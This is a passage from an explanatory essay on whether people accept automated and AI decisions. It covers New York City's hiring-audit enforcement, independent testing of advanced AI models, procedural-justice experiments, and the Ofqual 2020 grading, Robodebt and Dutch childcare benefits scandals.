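The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. Hoodline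 (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about such tools during the period the Comptroller examined. This low number is weak evidence of whether applicants are satisfied, since many wouldn't know that a tool had assessed them, and most who called might not have got through.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and a bill before the city council would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive investigations from the department, which has a new commissioner, more staff and more money. It advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

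Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A rejected applicant there can point to a rule against the discrimination itself, whereas Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and report it.

### Who tests the most advanced models

Outside evaluators also test the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, for dangerous abilities like helping with cyberattacks or evading human control. There are no groups of applicants to compare, and the people at risk include many who will never use the model. An individual appeal would make little sense for most of them, so public acceptance may depend more on who does the testing.

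Surveys suggest that people want outside checks when companies test their own models. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 72 per cent of American adults said independent experts should conduct safety tests. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that more than three quarters of respondents thought it important that government or independent regulators oversee AI safety, rather than private companies alone.

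The phrase "independent experts" sounds reassuring, and respondents didn't have to decide who would pay the experts or what the experts could see. The survey questions were also about AI safety in general, so the answers don't show whether people would be more willing to accept a particular model if it passed a test. Two disputes from late 2026 show how much the experts' funding and access matter, although neither is evidence of public opinion.

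The first case concerns contact between a company's staff and an outside evaluator. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

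Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, and staff can break its rules for doing so even when they mean well. But an evaluator that learns about a model mainly from the company's staff depends on what they feel free to tell it. The three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, an evaluator could have its own funding and management and still miss a problem that the staff knew about.

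The second dispute is about openness. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026).

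Government testers don't depend on an AI company for their pay, but the public has little basis for judging tests done in secret. Some secrecy may be necessary, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help attackers. The government could still publish what kinds of tests it runs and what results would lead it to object to a release.

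## Procedures when the outcome is unfavourable

Audits and safety tests assess a whole system, but most people experience a system through one decision. Psychologists use the term "outcome favourability" for whether that decision gives them what they wanted. Researchers and respondents easily confuse it with whether the decision was wrong or how often the system makes mistakes.

If 40 people apply for one job, 39 of them will get an unfavourable outcome even if the software makes no mistakes. An outcome is wrong only if it departs from the standard the company meant to apply, for instance because the software misread a date and rejected the best candidate. That mistake gives somebody else the job, so a wrong outcome can also be favourable. An error rate describes the system across many decisions, so software that wrongly rejects 30 per cent of qualified applicants may still have been right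 about a particular applicant.

The applicant knows for certain only that she didn't get the job. If she believes she was the best candidate, she will probably take the rejection as a sign that the software makes mistakes. An experiment that varies only whether people win or lose can therefore also change how accurate they think the system is. By contrast, the job seekers in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment knew each system's error rate but hadn't lost anything.

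### Why procedure might matter most to losers

The classic claim is that a fair procedure makes the most difference to people who get a bad result. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed the evidence and found this pattern in 45 independent samples. The pattern also means that the result matters more when the procedure is unfair. People who lost through an unfair procedure reacted worst.

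In a study by Jerald Greenberg, 102 students did clerical work and some of them got less pay than they had earned. The underpaid students stole the most money when the experimenter had also judged their work by a poor method or treated them insensitively. During a year-long pay freeze at a factory, half of the employees studied attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. The hardship that the freeze caused was unrelated to trust in management among these employees, but strongly related to it among the rest. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reports similar results for people who had lost their jobs in layoffs, people who were about to lose theirs, and colleagues who stayed.

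The review doesn't show how large this effect is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis because the studies measured different things, from theft to commitment to an employer. They instead counted how often researchers had found the pattern, and they list several studies that found no pattern or the reverse one. So even if the effect holds for decisions by software, we can't tell from the review whether a company could prevent most of the negative reaction to a rejection by handling it well.

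They also treated unfair and unfavourable outcomes as the same thing. They reasoned that people hardly separate the two, because most of us overestimate our own contribution and so see a good result as deserved. That may be true of people's perceptions, but the difference matters when judging what a procedure achieved. The underpaid students got a wrong outcome, while the factory workers got an unfavourable one that may have been justified. A good explanation can persuade the workers that the freeze was necessary, but it can't correct the students' pay.

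The pattern has several possible explanations. People may take a fair procedure as a sign that they will do better next time, which makes a single loss matter less. A fair procedure may also make them feel respected, so they care less about the material result. Or they may resent a loss only if they can easily imagine a better result and nobody has justified the one they got. The first explanation appeals to self-interest and the second is the relational account, but both predict that procedure matters most to losers, so the pattern doesn't show which is right.

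A fair procedure can also make losing more painful. Brockner notes in *High procedural fairness* that the pattern differs when people judge themselves. In one reviewed study of 69 students, self-esteem depended more on midterm exam results when the students thought the grading was fair. Someone who fails a fair exam has less reason to blame the exam. An applicant rejected after a careful review might likewise accept the decision more readily but think less of herself because of it.

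### Getting one's way

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) challenge the idea that authorities can win acceptance through procedure. They argue that earlier research often compared how fair people thought a procedure was with how willingly they accepted the result, but overlooked whether the procedure itself made people think it was fair. Authorities can directly control only the actual procedure, which may have little effect on what people think of it.

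Suppose that changing the procedure raises perceived fairness by *a*, and that each point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by *b*. The procedure then raises acceptance by *a* × *b*. Getting one's way also raises perceived fairness, by *c*, and raises acceptance directly, by *d*, so its total effect is *c* × *b* + *d*. If *a*, *c* and *d* were all 0.2 and *b* were 0.5, the procedure would raise acceptance by 0.1 and a favourable outcome would raise it by 0.3. Both would have changed perceived fairness by the same amount. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

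Esaiasson and colleagues estimated these effects in 27 experiments, mostly with high-school students. In 18 of them, people read about a decision such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. They first gave their own view, then learned who had decided (citizens in a referendum, politicians or expert officials) and what the decision was. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each, which the class would either donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The procedure for deciding varied at random between classes. Afterwards everyone rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

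The total effect of getting one's way was consistently about twice that of the procedure. Even this comparison favours procedure, because it includes direct votes, which are probably the most effective procedure a government has but can seldom be used. Whether experts or politicians decided rarely made any difference. In 25 of the 27 experiments, people who got their way also rated the procedure as fairer. A further experiment, with 1,001 Swedish adults, concerned a local ban on begging, which was being debated politically at the time. A favourable outcome again had a large effect on acceptance, while holding a referendum had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

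Both claims could be true, since losers may benefit more than winners from a fair procedure and still be much less willing to accept the decision. But the Swedish experiments weaken some of the evidence for the classic claim. Many of the workplace studies measured how fair employees thought a procedure was, and employees may have judged it more harshly because they got a worse result. Esaiasson and co-authors found a similar bias in a study of politicians who listened to citizens and explained their decisions. Citizens were more willing to accept a decision if they believed that the politicians had paid attention, but those who disliked the decision found that hard to believe.

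The factor of two can't be assumed to hold for a rejected loan. A ban on begging affects everyone in a town, and the researchers warn that people may react differently to decisions about individuals, such as a refused building permit. None of the experiments gave people who got an unfavourable outcome a chance to appeal.

### Nine surveys on legitimacy

Martin and Waldman tested an appeal and several other procedures in nine online surveys in the United States, each with between 384 and 538 people. Every respondent read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions about which adverts someone sees or which songs they hear, whether a platform removes a video, whether a grocery store hires an applicant, or whether an insurer pays a claim. Respondents then used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate", from −100 (strongly disagree) to +100 (strongly agree).

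One survey described only the decision. The others added different combinations of a good or bad outcome, a procedure, and something the decision was partly based on (the person's online activity, the day of the week, or the person's race). One survey described decisions made by humans. The researchers kept the surveys separate because they worried that a factor such as race would hide the effects of the others.

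In the survey that added only outcomes, a bad outcome lowered legitimacy by 43.90 points. An appeal made up for part of this:

| Outcome for the person | No procedure mentioned | With an appeal | Gain from the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33.23 | 35.83 | 2.60 |
| Bad | −4.07 | 17.89 | 21.96 |
| Difference | 37.30 | 17.94 | |

Without an appeal, a bad outcome scored 37.30 points lower than a good one. (The estimate of 43.90 is higher, probably because it leaves out the decisions about videos.) An appeal roughly halved the difference, to 17.94 points. It changed the rating of good outcomes so little that Martin and Waldman count this as no effect. A bad outcome with an appeal still scored 15.34 points below a good outcome without one.

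The appeal probably had a smaller effect than the table suggests. The table's two columns appear to come from different surveys, and every description in the second survey included some procedure. Within that survey, decisions with an appeal scored 8.33 points higher than decisions where the organisation only told people that a computer had decided, compared with an average gain of 12.28 in the table. Some of the difference may therefore come from mentioning any procedure at all, or from the surveys having different respondents.

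The classic claim predicts the pattern in the table, but the pattern also has a simpler explanation. An appeal gives a rejected applicant a second chance and is of no use to someone who got the job. The rejected applicant could value that chance because she wants mistakes corrected, because she wants a hearing, or just because she wants the job.

Some of the bad outcomes were also plainly wrong. A playlist full of songs "totally different from those that they like" is a failed recommendation, while a grocery store may have good reasons to turn an applicant down. Respondents may have been reacting to such mistakes, which could help explain why ratings fell more for adverts and music than for the more important decisions about jobs and insurance. Ratings fell from 50.21 for a good outcome to −9.31 for a bad one for adverts and music, and from 23.19 to −3.49 for jobs and insurance. Martin and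 Waldman suggest another reason, that people expect computers to get easy decisions right and punish them for failing.

The other procedures did much worse than the appeal. The table compares each with simply notifying people that a computer made the decision:

| Procedure | Points above or below notice, outcome not stated | Points above or below notice, outcome stated |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.54 | +8.33 |
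| Yearly independent audit | −3.01 | +2.96 |
| A professional who oversees the system | −6.49 | −0.44 |
| Impact assessment | −6.58 | −4.61 |

Martin and Waldman had expected every procedure to add legitimacy, and stronger procedures to add more. When respondents were not told the outcome, audits, human oversight and impact assessments all scored lower than notice alone. When they knew the outcome, audits scored slightly higher than notice, and human oversight no longer differed significantly from it. The low score for human oversight fits the earlier evidence that people value having a human make the decision much more than having a human supervise.

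Decisions described without any procedure or outcome averaged 25.53, compared with 18.58 when every description included a procedure. Perhaps mentioning an assessment or an overseer makes people wonder what could go wrong. By a rough calculation, a decision with an appeal scored about the same as one described without a procedure. An organisation may gain nothing by announcing its safeguards to people who have no complaint.

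### When the reason is worse than the result

Respondents considered a favourable decision based partly on race much less legitimate than an unfavourable one that didn't use race. The legitimacy score for a favourable decision fell from 33.23 to −34.18 when respondents learned that it was partly based on the person's race, and an appeal raised it only to −24.59. An unfavourable decision based partly on race scored −43.59, or −33.17 with an appeal.

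In the surveys that included these factors, an appeal scored on average less than two points higher than notice, a difference that chance could explain. An appeal did somewhat better for decisions based partly on the day of the week, which rose from −21.87 to −13.12. Martin and Waldman conclude that lawmakers should consider limiting which factors algorithms may use, since a procedure can't make up for one that people find wrong.

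The effect of race also qualifies the claim that outcomes dominate. Whether a human or a computer decided mattered far less than the outcome or the reason. With the same mix of outcomes and factors, human decisions averaged −17.11 and computer decisions −20.65. But all the respondents were judging outcomes that affected somebody else. People who have just received a good outcome themselves may find it easier to overlook how it was decided.

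### When people receive the result themselves

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers read about a new algorithm that would decide who gets a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. They then entered their worker IDs and were told that they had passed or failed. They believed the results were their own, but the researchers had assigned them at random, and told participants so at the end.

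Workers who failed the test rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Half the participants were shown similar error rates for every group, and half were shown large differences, such as 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women. The unequal rates lowered fairness ratings by about 0.40 points, less than half the effect of failing.

Part of this drop may reflect doubts about accuracy. Most participants had expected to pass, so a fail looked like a mistake, and one of the six questions in the fairness score was whether the process would make mistakes. But people who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did fail. They had less reason to think the algorithm had misjudged them, so disappointment itself probably played a part.

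How the organisation had built and used the algorithm made almost no difference to fairness ratings. The descriptions varied who designed it, whether it learned from data or followed experts' rules, whether the organisation published details, and whether staff considered each decision individually. Together these features explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. They also did not particularly help those who failed. The estimated benefit of having staff consider each case was 0.42 points lower among those who failed than among those who passed. This is the opposite of what the classic claim predicts, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

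Unequal error rates lowered perceived fairness more when the organisation published details of the algorithm. The researchers suggest that transparency may lead people to expect a fairer process. Participants also reacted more strongly to the unequal rates when the organisation outsourced the design, perhaps because they trusted an outside company less.

A more recent German experiment, *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), varied both explanations and outcomes. In it, 929 people submitted preferences to an AI system that would supposedly allocate tasks at work, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Before the result, participants saw no explanation, a short list of the factors the AI considered, or a long technical explanation with a diagram of a neural network. Each participant then got what they had asked for in two of the four cases.

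Outcome favourability was the strongest predictor of every measure, including fairness, trust and acceptance. The study reports the evidence as Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. For the effect of the outcome on acceptance, the factor was above 10¹⁵⁹. This establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the effect exists, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure an effect's size, so it can't be compared with the 1.04 points in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

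By contrast, the data on acceptance were about 300 times more likely if explanations had no effect than if they had one. Esch and colleagues had predicted that the short explanation would help most after an unfavourable outcome, but the data favoured no such effect by a factor of more than 70. As they acknowledge, however, their explanations covered how the AI made decisions in general, not why a participant had lost. Participants also knew that the system was a test and that nobody would take away their garden plot.

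That difference matters in Henning and Langenbach's refusal letters, where reasons about the individual case made a refusal seem much fairer without changing it. This suggests that losers can value a procedure even when it can't reverse their loss. General information about a system probably matters little to them, while a reason for their own refusal or a real chance to challenge it matters more. Confirming this would require a single experiment that gives both winners and losers each kind of procedure.

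### Losing a vote

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a collective decision "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues studied it in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), using an experiment with 181 online workers in the United States. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for hiring domestic workers. However they voted, they always learned that the decision had gone the other way.

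The researchers varied two things independently. About half of the participants had earlier spent some 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and views. About half of all participants saw an interactive chart before the decision, which positioned other participants by their level of support for the proposal, as predicted by an AI model. Viewers could open a person's profile, read parts of their interview and hear their voice, and were asked to explore three people with different views.

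The chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of it by 0.77, both large effects. It raised willingness to go along with the decision by about half as much (0.34), and that estimate is less certain. The chart didn't measurably change participants' own opinions on the proposals, so apparently some of them could trust a decision more while still thinking it mistaken.

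The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but didn't significantly raise their trust in the decision. It also seemed to weaken the chart's effect. The chart raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not done an interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees took defeat harder because they had invested more in the process. This resembles the frustration effect that Folger and his colleagues found in people who spoke up and still got an unfair share.

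The researchers designed the chart to let people hear one another's experiences, but it also showed those on the losing side that they were outnumbered. The profiles shown were selected so that average predicted support matched the announced result, so a participant who wanted a higher minimum wage saw mostly people who opposed it. Some people who hadn't seen the chart said in later interviews that they suspected the researchers had rigged the vote. The chart may have reassured those who saw it that the result reflected what most people wanted. If so, they trusted the result partly because it looked correct. Participants who listened to more of the recordings felt more connected to the others and were more likely to say their views had shifted, but the researchers found few other effects of listening. This makes it less likely that the voices alone produced the gain in trust, although participants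 chose how much to listen.

Since everyone lost, the experiment can't show whether the chart matters more to losers than to winners. Nobody's wages depended on the vote either.

Individual decisions differ from votes in a more basic way. In a vote, other people's wishes make the result right, so learning about them gives the loser a reason to accept it, but the wishes of a bank's other customers don't make it right to refuse a particular borrower. The closest individual case is probably the allocation of something scarce. A mother who doesn't get a kindergarten place, for example, might accept this more readily if she learned how badly other families needed one. But if the office refused her because its software had misread her address, hearing about those families wouldn't correct the mistake.

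## When acceptance and real protection differ

Suppose the mother whose kindergarten application failed because of a misread address has a kind conversation with the office and goes home content, even though she still has no kindergarten place. Designers and regulators have to decide whether acceptance like hers is worth aiming for.

### Why regulators might aim for acceptance

People who accept a procedure are more likely to go along with its results. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews evidence from civil cases in which American courts required arbitration but let either side reject the award and go to trial. Across nine states, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly associated with how fair they found the procedure (a standardised weight of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). These decisions are better evidence than survey answers because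 rejecting an award has consequences. But nobody randomly assigned litigants to fair or unfair hearings, and research on policing gives reason to doubt that fair treatment always raises compliance.

People will also put up with delay to get a hearing. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to informal arbitration, hoping to save court time. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent, and cases took longer to finish. Both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side mattered more to them than winning or saving money.

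An office can also learn from whether people accept its procedures, because the people who deal with it know things its managers may not, such as whether the official listened or whether the letter answered their question. If one group of claimants rates its treatment much worse than others do, the office has reason to investigate, even though the ratings don't prove mistreatment.

A different argument is that institutions owe people a hearing and reasons. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, defined adjudication as a process in which the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair has to be impartial, but doesn't have to hear a farmer's case for his bull. Fuller argued that when people take part by giving reasons, the decision must be open to rational defence, or the proceeding becomes "a farce". An election result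 doesn't need a rational defence, because people take part by voting rather than by giving reasons.

In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron lists ten protections that a government should provide before imposing a penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone. They include an impartial tribunal, representation, the chance to present evidence and question witnesses, reasons that address the arguments, and an appeal. He bases these protections on dignity. Applying a rule to a person, he writes, is not like deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house", because the person has her own view of how the rule applies to her.

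Fuller and Waldron give stronger reasons for holding hearings than for aiming at acceptance. If the state owes a benefit claimant a hearing, it owes her one even if she would have been satisfied without it, and her satisfaction doesn't show that she got a proper one. Waldron also admits that hearings make it harder for others to predict how officials will apply a rule, because hearings let people argue about what the rule means.

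Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defends perceived legitimacy as a regulatory aim separate from making systems accurate and safe. His main example is social media, which gave people far more ways to publish and be heard, yet the public kept disputing the companies' right to set the rules. He wants rules for important AI systems to be made by bodies whose right to make rules the public already recognises, and explained in familiar forms. He also wants "a credible second look" at decisions, with impartial reviewers, published deadlines, and remedies that can change the rule as well as the result. Much of this would protect people whether or not it raised acceptance, but an operator that cared only about acceptance could look for something easier.

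### Acceptance at a low price

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword, because an authority can use courtesy and a chance to speak to distract people from an unfair result. A colleague of his watched lawyers work out a settlement with a judge without their clients present. One lawyer warned that his client might refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claims staff more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

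The woman in the courtroom may have valued having a judge's attention. Or she may have thought her story could still affect the settlement, in which case she accepted it because of a false belief. One way to tell which is to ask whether she would have stayed content if she had learned that everything was already agreed.

The experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley suggests that some people value commenting on a decision even when they know it is final. But participants who commented on a final target also felt more in control than people who had no say, although the experimenter only listened and then repeated the original target. The researchers warned that such false impressions of control would be even more likely where a decision-maker hides that comments change nothing.

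Legal forms can also lead people to accept policies that may not deserve it. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which Chinese respondents saw policies with a legal basis as more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for online censorship, though voice, neutrality and respectful treatment had larger effects. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules and appoints review boards that change little in practice; placebic explanations are a small-scale version of this.

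Critics of procedural justice research sometimes call such contentment "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how a system works against them. MacCoun notes that many scholars are uncomfortable with the term because it implies that researchers understand people's lives better than those people do. People's standards also shift. In a study by Tyler, Huo and Lind, people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one that would get them the best result, but once they had a result, they judged the procedure by how they had been treated. Perhaps experience had taught them what mattered, or they were reconciling themselves to a result they couldn't change. If an operator surveys people only afterwards, they will give courtesy more weight than they would have beforehand.

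One alternative is to aim for results that people see as just. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law article about criminal justice, calls this "moral credibility" and puts it ahead of perceived legitimacy in the uncommon cases where a system can pursue only one. The robed judge's method would then be less useful, because the settlement itself would have to seem fair. But moral credibility also depends on perception, and the public can be wrong about what someone deserves.

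### Testing a procedure twice

MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does. An organisation could ask the people affected whether they accept the procedure and its decisions, and separately measure how many wrong decisions the procedure corrects.

Suppose a benefits office sends out demands for repayment, some of them mistaken. Its procedure could do well or badly on either test:

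| | Corrects many mistakes | Corrects few or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people accept it** | An official phones people before sending a demand, goes through their payslips with them and drops the demand if it is wrong | A courteous official listens to each complaint for half an hour but has no power to change the demand |
| **Most people reject it** | The office checks every demand against payroll records and cancels the wrong ones, but never explains or discusses any of them | An online form asks for payslips from five years ago and confirms the demand if they are missing |

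The courteous but powerless official illustrates the danger MacCoun describes. The unexplained payroll check carries the opposite risk. A regulator that looked only at acceptance might scrap the check and leave people paying money they don't owe. Keeping it and adding an explanation and a phone number would be better.

Appeal statistics can make the second test look easier than it is. Suppose the office sends 1,000 demands and 200 are wrong. Only 20 of the people with wrong demands appeal, and 18 of them win. Another 30 people appeal against correct demands and lose. Appeals therefore correct only 18 of the 200 wrong demands, or 9 per cent, even though reviewers decide 48 of the 50 cases correctly and 36 per cent of appeals succeed. To learn how many wrong demands go uncorrected, the office would have to check a random sample of all its demands, including those that nobody challenged.

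When the office tests whether people accept a procedure, it should ask those who lost as well as those who won, and tell them what the procedure could and couldn't change. If people are satisfied with an official only until they learn that he was powerless, the office has misled them.

Scoring acceptance and accuracy separately would stop an organisation from presenting satisfied customers as proof that its procedure protects people. The organisation would still have to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for acceptance, or the reverse.

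### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the pandemic. It directed Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to have grades calculated instead and to keep them from rising much above the previous year's. Schools submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades based on the school's past results and pupils' earlier attainment.

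Ofqual consulted on the plan and received 12,623 responses in two weeks. According to its *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020), 89 per cent of respondents agreed with the aims of the adjustment. A smaller majority supported giving more weight to schools' past results than to teachers' grades, by 54 per cent against 33. Ofqual acknowledged that such a model couldn't reflect a pupil who did better than the statistics predicted, and said disappointed pupils could sit an exam in the autumn.

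The public didn't see the full method in time to challenge it. Robert Halfon (2020), who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, recounts that the committee called on 7 July for Ofqual to publish the model immediately. Ofqual published the details on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. (A-levels are the exams that largely decide university places in England.)

Pupils also had few ways to challenge a grade. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) explains that schools and colleges appealed on pupils' behalf. The grounds included the exam board having used the wrong data and, as FE Week's *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A-levels* (2020) reports, past results not being a reliable basis for predicting that year's. A pupil who was better than earlier pupils at her school could not appeal herself. Pupils could complain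 about bias or discrimination and call a helpline, but they couldn't appeal against their teachers' judgement of their grade or rank.

The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades from the teachers' estimates, and pupils protested. Within days the government let everyone keep the higher of the two grades, according to The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer*. Ministers had first tried to add an appeal based on mock exams. Ofqual's chair later said the appeal would have given about 85 per cent of pupils their teachers' grades, but only after a very long time, according to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*.

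Fuller's work helps explain why appeals fitted this system so badly. He called a problem "polycentric" if changing one part changes the others, as pulling one strand of a spider's web shifts the tension everywhere. He thought adjudication was unsuitable for such problems, because the parties have no single clear issue to argue about. Grades that must match last year's pattern are polycentric, because if one pupil moves up, either another moves down or the overall results rise. An exam avoids much of this difficulty, because each pupil can show what she can do.

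The consultation asked people about the plan before anyone had lost by it, and at that point they appeared to accept it. In his September 2020 *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor wrote that people easily believe a policy is fair overall, but that this belief changes quickly once the policy affects individuals. He said the approach had lost public confidence even where it worked exactly as intended. The autumn exams didn't help much, because schools stayed closed for longer than expected and many pupils couldn't keep their university places while they waited.

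The evidence on errors is mixed. Ofqual found that the gap in results between richer and poorer pupils had not widened. It also estimated that about 0.2 per cent of grades involved bright pupils at schools with weak past results, but it couldn't tell in advance which of these were wrong. The model couldn't adjust grades in very small classes, which particularly helped private schools. The Office for Statistics Regulation's March 2021 review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that few individual grades were checked before results day because the regulators expected appeals to catch the problems. Nobody knows how many grades were wrong in total, because the exams never took place.

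Taylor concluded that a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, and pointed out that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar models. The Office for Statistics Regulation agrees that all four models failed to win public confidence, but it also describes their methods as similar in concept. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of how people would have reacted to a very different model. The minutes of Ofqual's board also show that it had serious doubts beforehand about whether the system could be fair to individual students, according to a letter from the Education Committee published by UK Parliament.

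The reversal doesn't show that people preferred teachers' grades as a procedure, because nobody's grade went down. Some over-generous grades probably stood, but in January 2021 the education secretary still promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". Official scrutiny continued into October 2025, when the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic published as evidence the Cabinet Office's *Exam results 2020* (2020), written in the month of the reversal.

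### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simpler arithmetic and did more direct financial harm. People on certain benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If people didn't supply fortnightly details, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much even in the fortnights when she truthfully reported no income. The government would demand money back, and she would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

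People could ask for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings or apply them to everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people had no way to learn of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements, but didn't say whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and that government lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014.

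The tribunal appeal therefore corrected some individual debts but did not remove the cause of the errors, as with Facebook's "real name" policy. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount.

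The government repaid the money and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, but decided in February 2025 to do so. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. By law, it must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law, which should make it harder for a department to lose a case without public notice and continue as before.

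### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, many parents who appealed lost in court as well. The tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and could claim them back. If it suspected fraud or found a gap in the paperwork, it often demanded back the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her own contribution could owe all €10,000.

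From 2013, a risk model helped determine which applications officials would check, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that officials who checked high-risk applications could see the parent's file but got no information about why the model had flagged the application.

Parents could file an objection with the tax authority and then go to court. The authority often took a long time to answer objections, and it gave some parents and judges incomplete files. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The parliamentary report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) criticised judges as well as ministers, officials and parliament.

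These parents formally had several of the protections on Waldron's list, including a court and an appeal. Testing the procedure for errors might also have missed the problem, because testers who counted only departures from the rule as the court read it would have classed the €10,000 demand as correct. Satisfaction surveys and error rates don't measure whether the rule is just, so someone also has to judge that.

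The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), found that parliament, government and the courts had all failed the people affected, and warned that it could happen again. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and was still dealing with claims for further losses.

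### Using a system without accepting it

None of these three authorities won acceptance easily. In England, according to Taylor, the equality checks, the prospect of appeals and the autumn exams did not make up for pupils' sense of unfairness. This suggests that people are hard to placate when the loss is large and they can see that something is wrong. But these cases are famous because people protested and sued. A procedure that soothed people while leaving its mistakes in place would seldom lead to an official inquiry, so we can't tell from scandals how common such procedures are.

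Behaviour is a poor guide to acceptance too. Many Australians repaid debts they didn't owe, some because they trusted the government's figures and others because they couldn't find their payslips or feared debt collectors. The payment records don't distinguish between them. The job seekers who doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but would apply anyway are a milder example. The litigants in the arbitration study could reject the award and go to trial, so their acceptance is better evidence of what they thought.

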